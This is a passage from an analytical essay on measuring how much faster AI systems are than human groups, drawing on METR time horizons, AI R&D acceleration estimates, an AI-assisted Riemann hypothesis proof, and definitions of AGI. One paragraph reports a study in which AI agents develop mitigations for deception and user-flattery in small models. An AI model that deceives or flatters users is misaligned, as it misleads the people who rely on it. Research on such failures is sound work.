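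Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. A job that takes METR's contractor two hours might take an insider 40 minutes, so the same AI's horizon would be a third as long if measured against the insider. That leaves a factor of about ten to explain. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. But METR says that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test, so a large part of the gap is probably real.

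The wording of a milestone can hide this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't contradict the 46% figure, because "can" doesn't specify a success rate. The same description would fit an AI that completes only one in ten three-day tasks.

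### Why a long horizon says little about groups

METR counts work as one long task only if people can't easily split it. By this rule, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. This makes sense for measuring whether an AI can keep track of a complicated job, but it leaves out the work at which large groups have the biggest advantage.

Suppose 1,000 people have a week to do 1,000 unrelated jobs, each of which takes one person a week. Together they do about 20 years of work. A thousand copies of an AI with a one-week horizon could finish around half the jobs at the first attempt, probably in less than a week. The AI would be competing with the group even though its horizon was far shorter than 20 years.

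An AI with a 20-year horizon might still be slower than a group. It would have an even chance of completing a project that takes one person 20 years, but the horizon doesn't limit how long the AI can take. If the AI needed three years and a team of fifty needed one, its speed factor would be 0.33. The human time is also based on one kind of professional, whereas a real team might include a chemist, a lawyer and a factory manager.

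Forecasters have had the same difficulty predicting when AI could replace a software company's programmers. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues explained that they wanted an alternative to time horizons because they couldn't say what horizon this would require, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to a 2,000-hour work year in about 20 months, but that would still be the work of one person new to the project.

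### Contests with equal time

A contest can measure speed more directly, because people and AI agents get the same number of hours. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran such a contest in *RE-Bench*, giving human experts and AI agents the same seven open-ended problems in AI research, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents improved quickly at first and then slowly, while the experts needed time to understand the problem but kept improving.

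The agents therefore had no single speed factor. They matched people's two-hour results in less than two hours, a speed factor above 1, but needed more than eight hours to match people's eight-hour results, a speed factor below 1. A definition that sets a low quality bar will make such a system look fast.

The 32-hour result came from separate attempts. Four people who had never met could each spend eight hours on a problem, and only the best score would count. They would be a group only in a very weak sense, since they couldn't divide the problem or tell one another what failed. Four colleagues working together might have done better, or they might all have followed the same bad idea.

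The agents in this experiment date from 2024 and are now obsolete. METR uses RE-Bench in *Time Horizon 1.1*, and by early 2026 the newest models could do most of the tasks in that collection.

Newer tests focus on work that people still do better than models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is no speed factor for such tasks yet, because a model that produces a useless test hasn't matched the human result, however quickly it works.

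### Three comparisons with groups

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives three-person university teams five hours to solve a set of problems on one shared computer. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in that year's final, while the best human team solved 11. To calculate a speed factor, we would also need to know when the system solved its eleventh problem. If the system took two and a half hours to solve 11 problems and the team took the full five, the speed factor would be 2. The comparison is clean because both sides had the same time limit and a computer judged the answers. But the problems were short puzzles with known solutions, and the human contestants were students.

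Forecasting allows a comparison with more experienced people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year earlier it had been 20 points.

A tie is the ideal starting point for a speed factor, because the two sides' work is equally good and only their time needs comparing. If the professionals spent 30 minutes on a question and the bots spent three, the bots would have a speed factor of 10. But both sides were scored on accuracy, so neither had a reason to finish as fast as it could. If the organizers chose the ten best bots after seeing the scores, the comparison could also overstate the bots' ability, because some would have been chosen through luck.

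The third comparison is closer to science. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering the user, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

But supplying ideas is only a small part of a researcher's work. Twenty-eight people working together for a month would test their ideas, drop most of them and improve the rest. The agents could also measure failures, so they could tell at once whether a method helped. The result is good evidence that AI can do this kind of research well, but we can't tell from it how long a team of 28 would have needed to match the agents.

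The groups in these comparisons have between 3 and 28 members, while Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI refers to tens of thousands. Group size affects the result most when people can divide the work, but none of the three comparisons let a large group divide a project.

### Speed-ups inside AI companies

An AI company's own past speed is another baseline. If a company improves its models twice as fast as it used to because of AI, then people with the new AI are working twice as fast as the same kind of organization without it. This measures people and AI together, so it can't show how fast the AI would be alone. But the comparison uses a large group of people doing their normal work, so nobody has to pay them to take part in an experiment.

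The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method and figures.

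Their main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

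Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used these figures to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips and experiments. In the group's most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance.

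Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that AI hadn't significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

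Anthropic publishes a different kind of figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they allocate computing power. The share of research helps us judge how much a company depends on its AI, but we can't convert it into a speed. If AI does half of the original work instantly and people do the other half at their old pace, the work goes twice as fast. If people still do all the original work and AI adds an equal amount that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, AI's share is also half, but the original work goes no faster.

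### Why the company estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement may be real, since Anthropic could be getting more out of its AI than Google is. The figures also measure different things.

Kavukcuoglu's remark can be consistent with his company's report from October. Suppose a laboratory gains ten points a year on some index, and its older methods gradually decline until they yield only six. If AI supplies the other four, it is a major factor in the lab's progress, yet the pace hasn't changed. The speed-up is 1 compared with the past, but about 1.7 compared with what would have happened without AI. A definition needs the second comparison, which is hard to measure because no company runs a second laboratory without AI.

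The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data from public models alone could show a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes that explanation hard to believe and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders usually can't do this calculation. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative.

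Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, such as a new training method, and people might attribute that acceleration to automated research. Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models improved two to three times as fast as scores for other models. Reasoning models can't fully explain METR's result, because they had already appeared during METR's earlier period.

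Measures of activity tend to give the highest numbers. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those figures. One reason, according to METR's survey of AI users, is that people take on tasks that are worth doing only because AI makes them quick. If AI takes one hour to write a report that would take a person 20 hours, but nobody needed the report, the worker hasn't saved any time.

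These differences matter when a company's obligations depend on a number. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

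Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On METR's central figures, whether it has depends on how much of the speedup AI must cause. Overall progress has doubled, and AI plausibly caused most of the increase, which would be enough if AI only has to be the main cause. If AI must account for the whole factor of two, its estimated factor of 1.7 falls short. But that estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so it is too uncertain to show whether a company has passed exactly 2. A threshold like this needs a rule about uncertainty, such as treating the company as over the line once the upper end of the range reaches 2.

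### What a direct group baseline would cost

A tester could instead hire a group and time it. Paying 100 experts $150 an hour to work full time on one project for three months would cost $7.8 million for 52,000 hours of work, before any equipment or management. An eight-hour attempt by one such expert would cost $1,200.

Timing one group isn't enough, because another group of 100 experts might be much faster or slower. If groups typically differ by a factor of 1.5, hiring more groups only slowly reduces the uncertainty about a typical group's time.

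| Groups timed on one project | Wages | 95% range around the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.8 million | A factor of 2.2 either way |
| 5 | $39 million | A factor of 1.4 either way |
| 20 | $156 million | A factor of 1.2 either way |

Timing five groups on each of twenty projects would occupy 10,000 experts for three months and cost $780 million. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, timing one group on one problem would occupy 30,000 experts for ten years and cost about $90 billion at the same wage.

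If a group hasn't finished after three months, the tester knows only the minimum time it needs. The tester can avoid this by grading whatever the group has produced by the deadline and measuring how long the AI takes to produce something equally good. AI also improves while the people work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow by almost 80% during the experiment. The tester can compare later systems with the same human results, but only if the solutions stay secret, because an AI trained on them could just repeat them.

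### What extrapolation assumes

Nobody pays to time the group directly, so people estimate its time from smaller measurements. They ask experts how long one person would need, then adjust for the size of the group with an exponent such as λ, the penalty for working in parallel, and the errors from the two steps multiply.

Suppose experts estimate that a project would take one person 50,000 hours, but they could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If λ is 0.5, a group of 100 would be 10 times as fast as one person, and if λ is 0.75, about 32 times as fast. The group could therefore take roughly 690 to 11,500 hours. If an AI finishes the project in 500 hours, its speed factor is between 1.4 and 23. A threshold of 10 falls within that range, so two honest testers could disagree about whether the AI meets it even if they agree on how long the AI took.

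Extrapolating through time also assumes that the trend will keep its shape. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when AI could replace a company's human researchers. Extending the speed-ups that people report in their own work gave mid-2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they required it to match the 1.7-fold speed-up. When they also required it to match an earlier speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date was later, only because the added data point implied slower growth.

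A cheaper experiment could make such estimates more trustworthy. Experts could predict how long a group of 100 would need for each of twenty projects, and the tester could then time one group on each of four projects chosen at random, for about $31 million in wages. If all four groups took about twice as long as predicted, the tester could double the other sixteen estimates. If one group took half as long as predicted and another took five times as long, the estimates would be too unreliable to support a threshold of 10. Four results are too few to measure the error precisely, but most claims about large groups currently aren't backed by any such tests.

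## Judge a real result against the work of a whole field

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate very precisely how many primes are below any given number. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. People had failed to prove it for 167 years, so this looks like a clear case of an AI outpacing a whole field, though nobody knows how much longer people would have taken.

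### A proof that computers accept and people can't yet follow

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

The result clearly meets one standard of quality, correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept it. One of these programs took 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking added about a day to the completion time.

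Understanding the proof is taking longer. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but its November 22 draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Three days later, a team at Anthropic and Claude posted a shorter Lean version, 76,000 lines long, that also passed the computer checks. The work was finished by November 20 if a definition requires only a correct proof, but it was still unfinished at the end of the month if specialists must be able to explain the proof and build on it.

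### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

His main example concerns an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The argument depends on how many times a root is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating this repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have √X links, so a sum up to one million would need a thousand links. Alpöge says there were tens of such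 moments.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Quanta Magazine also thinks that this result, unlike other recent ones, needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Alpöge's account shows that he contributed a lot, but it can't show that Claude would have failed without him. Either way, the 2026 result shows how long a mathematician and an AI took together, not how long the AI would have taken alone.

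Bylines don't help to separate the two, because they follow company policy and don't show how much of the work an AI did. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI signs its recent mathematical results with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind's researchers still sign their own names.

### How long the AI took

The timeline in Alpöge's note covers 41 days, from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. But he also describes months of work with Claude. In a passage that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re*, Alpöge says that as a student he secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool it might need. If we ignore what either side learned before receiving the task, his student years don't count, but it's still unclear when the task began.

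It could have begun in August, when an Anthropic employee told Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros are where Riemann expected, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

No public figure seems to exist for the computing power behind the November proof. OpenAI gave more detail about its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, reports that the successful group of roughly 10,000 agents took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution and another 17 to put it into Lean and check it. The first 88 hours amount to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous running for one agent. If the Riemann proof took a similar amount of computation, a definition with a cost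 limit might exclude it.

### When the human clock starts

The speed factor of about 1,500, found by dividing 167 years by 41 days, rests on a bad comparison. The web page *proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Riemann as writing that he had put the proof aside after "some quick unsuccessful attempts" because he didn't need it for his immediate purpose. The mathematicians of 1859 also lacked the methods that the 2026 proof uses.

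People developed many of those methods over the following 167 years. Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results behind the Lean proof, which also builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Alpöge and Claude therefore started with much of the work already done. Their achievement still counts, because any human team would have used the same literature. But a fair comparison of speed has to give both sides that literature and time them from the same day.

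The historical effort was also smaller than 167 years suggests. There is no reliable count of the people who tried to prove the hypothesis, and much of the work around it was not aimed at a proof. Williams mentions hundreds of papers and books about what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Even Alpöge, who cared about the problem more than almost anyone, had planned to leave it for decades.

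If the equivalent of 100 people had worked full time on proving the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, which is probably a generous estimate, they would have put in 16,700 person-years. The group in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI puts in between 100,000 and a million. Mathematicians failed to prove the hypothesis between 2010 and 2020, but we can't infer from this that tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts would have failed.

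### What people would have needed next

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. It is very hard to predict how long a group will take to have an idea like that.

Experts can sometimes tell that a particular approach won't work. In August, the mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from approaches like Claude's to the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the problem was no closer to a solution. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had solved it using a different approach.

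Forecasts don't show how long people would have taken without AI either. Mowshowitz reports that the forecasting site Metaculus was predicting a proof in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. All these forecasts allowed for help from AI and were still 9 to 24 years too late. People working without AI might have taken much longer, or might have been close to a proof.

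| Further time people would have needed | Speed factor if the AI took 41 days | Speed factor if it took three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 4 |
| 10 years | 89 | 40 |
| 50 years | 445 | 200 |

Other people might have needed as little as one year. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival draft of more than 900 pages without AI, and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it is far from ready and has many problems. If he can repair it within a year, the field was much closer to a proof than almost anyone thought, but if he can't, we learn very little about how long other people would have taken.

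It's easier to estimate how long people would take when they already know how to do the work. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a job that Anthropic said people had expected to take years. If that means five years, the speed factor is 166. But Andrew Wiles had already found the proof, so the translation is weak evidence about how fast AI makes discoveries.

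### Two laboratories prove VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Written out in full, each is a sum of six products for a 3-by-3 grid and about 10³² products for a 30-by-30 grid. The determinant has a shortcut that needs far fewer steps, but the theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications.

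Both proofs have Lean versions, so the standard of quality is again clear. Because two companies' systems reached the result, success is less likely to have depended on one unusually skilled person guiding the system or one lucky run. But we can't calculate a speed factor from the two release dates, because they don't show when either system started. As before, nobody knows how much longer people would have needed either. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

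### The Bun port

Genewein and colleagues give a very different example, an AI that rewrote Bun's 500,000-line codebase in another programming language in under two weeks. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) and discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude.

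*The Rustification of Bun* reports Sumner's estimate that a rewrite by hand would take "a small team of engineers a full year". Claude took 11 days and wrote over a million lines, at a cost of about $165,000. At its peak speed of 1,300 lines a minute, it could have written a million lines in about 13 hours, so writing speed clearly did not determine the completion time.

But how long the AI took depends on what counts as finished. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, dates the port to May 3–14 and notes that there was still no stable release on July 27. He adds that the $165,000 doesn't seem to include the cost of the servers used to test the code. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists missed release dates up to August 17. Anthropic was already using the new version, though. Sumner said that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had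 included it since June 17, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found evidence of it in his own copy.

| The AI's clock stops when | Days since May 3 | Speed factor against one year |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's developers accept the code | 11 | 33 |
| Claude Code includes it | 45 | 8 |
| There is a stable public release | More than 106 | Less than 3.5 |

The last row may be unfair to the AI. The planned release also included thousands of fixes, and a human team might have faced months of delay after its year of work too. The one-year estimate and the AI's time need to be measured to the same endpoint.

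The three cases fill different blanks in the template for comparing an AI with a group.

| Blank | Riemann hypothesis | VP ≠ VNP | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One theorem | One theorem | One software port |
| Quality bar | Correct proof | Correct proof | Disputed |
| Group size | Unknown | Unknown | A small team |
| Human tools | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Group time | Unknown | Unknown | One year, estimated |
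| Speed factor | Unknown | Unknown | 33, 8 or less than 3.5 |

Bun fills the most blanks, but it compares AI with a small team, so it can't show that an AI is faster than a whole field. The two theorems are stronger evidence about quality, because AI helped produce results that whole fields had wanted for decades.

### Solved problems are the ones we hear about

Companies announce the problems their AI solves but rarely mention its failures. Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August became news because it led to another result. MindStudio reports Claude tried roughly 650 approaches that didn't work. Williams says OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. That number would be much more impressive if the company had tried 1,000 problems than if it had tried 100,000.

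P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on December 3, 2026, so AI has no completion time for it. An average over solved problems leaves out such cases. If an AI took a month to solve each of 10 problems from a list of 200, and people would have needed ten years for each, its speed factor on those 10 would be 120, even though it failed to solve 95% of the list.

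Testing only on famous open problems creates a bias in the other direction. It will make people look slower than they are at mathematics in general, because these are the problems they have failed to solve. The Poincaré conjecture, for example, was on the same list of million-dollar open problems as the Riemann hypothesis until Grigori Perelman proved it in the early 2000s, so the test would now leave it out.

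The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as an example picked after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This makes the proof much better evidence than a typical result from a batch of 706. But it's still one problem, and Williams notes that the ability to solve it may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

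Companies could provide better evidence by publishing a list of problems, a time limit and a computing budget before their AI attempts the problems, and then reporting every failure. If the list also included problems that mathematicians had just solved but not yet published, testers could compare some of the AI's times with real human times.

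## How definitions by breadth differ

In November 2026, the month in which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. This result would count under a breadth-based definition but not under a speed-based definition that covered only mathematics.

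Four influential breadth-based definitions differ widely in what they cover. One covers every task a computer can simulate, another covers most tasks skilled people do without using their bodies, a third covers most work people pay for, and the fourth covers the abilities psychologists test.

### Every task that a computer can simulate

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, which includes games, exams and jobs. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. The best guess is one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

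An agent's score adds up its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a long list of random coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

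Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 more bits than another counts about a millionth as much. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

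The score rewards breadth. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that only records which actions have led to rewards scores higher. But the weighting is a poor fit for a definition about science and engineering, since a realistic simulation of a jet engine would get almost no weight compared with a simple guessing game.

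Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for each environment. This means knowing what every shorter program eventually does, but some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter stress that they are offering a definition rather than a test, and suggest estimating the score by trying an agent in a random sample of environments. The result would also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents.

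The formula doesn't measure how fast the agent thinks. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that needs a century for each move scores the same as one that needs a millisecond. Legg and Hutter left speed out deliberately, because they consider limits on resources, including time, "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. An agent scores higher if it learns from fewer observations, but not if it finishes sooner.

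### Levels based on skilled people

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates a system's performance separately from its generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the upper levels, and METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, describes the lowest.

| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Matches unskilled people |
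| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow version and a general one. To count as general, a system must reach the level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso, while the chatbots of 2024 were only "Emerging AGI".

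The top level compares the system with individuals. An AI that did every task slightly better than the best person at that task would reach that level, but a good team might still beat the AI. DeepMind's later definition of ASI avoids this problem by requiring the system to outperform a large group.

As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of generality instead. This seems right, since an AI that was an expert in law, medicine and accounting but useless at everything else would be far from narrow but still not general. Rating systems by the level they reach on "most" tasks also hides differences, because two systems that were both experts at 60% of tasks could get the same rating even if one was competent at the remaining 40% and the other couldn't do them at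 all.

### Work that people pay for

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Wages are a natural way to weight jobs under this definition, so a job that accounts for 2% of all wages can count twice as much as one that accounts for 1%.

Economic value is an unstable measure because AI changes the price of work. Suppose AI becomes better than people at work that earns $60 of every $100 in wages, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%. The same work is now worth $6 out of a total of $46, or 13%, so the AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work only at the old prices. In an essay on their site AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that people will move to jobs that AI hasn't yet automated, so the human side of the comparison keeps changing too. A definition could fix the prices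 and the list of jobs at a past date, much as DeepMind fixes its human group's technology at the 2010 level.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a simpler economic test, defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to check, but a narrow product can also make a lot of money, as the iPhone has. OpenAI now seems to put less weight on the idea of AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts the charter's focus on a future AGI with the company's 2026 principles, which deal more with the present.

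### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a single well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many kinds of test and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The abilities are grouped into ten domains worth 10 points each, and AGI requires all 100 points.

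| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing memories because they couldn't keep learning from experience. A model with this ability would, for example, remember the name of someone a user introduced the day before. Developers partly compensate by giving models very long documents to read at the start of each task, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

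The speed score covers ten simple skills worth one point each, such as reading, copying text, reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic, but were too slow at tasks involving images or sound, or couldn't do them at all. GPT-5 therefore scored no higher than GPT-4 on speed, although it could do far more work in a given time. The tests measure how quickly a system handles tiny tasks, not how long it would take to finish a project.

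The score also has a ceiling. An AI that reads a book in a second gets the same point as one that reads at an educated adult's pace. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis on its own wouldn't score any higher there. A ceiling makes sense for a definition of human-level AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people from theirs. But because of it, raising the pass mark can't turn the score into a definition of superintelligence.

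*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats speed in a more useful way. It also lists ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, but leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. It recommends measuring speed separately in every faculty. Separate measurements would show that an AI reasons quickly but takes an hour to understand a photograph, whereas a single speed domain would blend the two speeds.

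### Weights and averages

Equal weights are simple, but they don't follow from psychological theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and gives half the score to sensorimotor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. The other half is an average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 39% under this weighting if we use the table's scores for the four closest domains and assume that a chatbot has no sensorimotor ability.

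| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for ten domains | 27% | 57% |
| Half the weight on sensorimotor ability | 13% | 39% |
| Lowest domain only | 0% | 0% |
| Domains with at least nine points | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

An average can also hide a critical weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI could score 90% overall and still be unable to form any new memories, which would severely limit what it could do. They recommend reporting the scores for all ten domains along with the total.

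*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires a system to reach a threshold in every family of tasks, based on its worst result in each, instead of averaging across domains. This suits a definition, because no amount of mathematical ability can compensate for missing memory. It's less useful for tracking progress, though. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have the same lowest score, so that score alone would show no change between 2023 and 2025.

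*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reasonably defends the ten domains on the grounds that the people proposing the definition can't revise the psychological theory behind them, so they can't drop a domain just because a model they favour fails it. But they can still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and how to add up the results.

### Which humans

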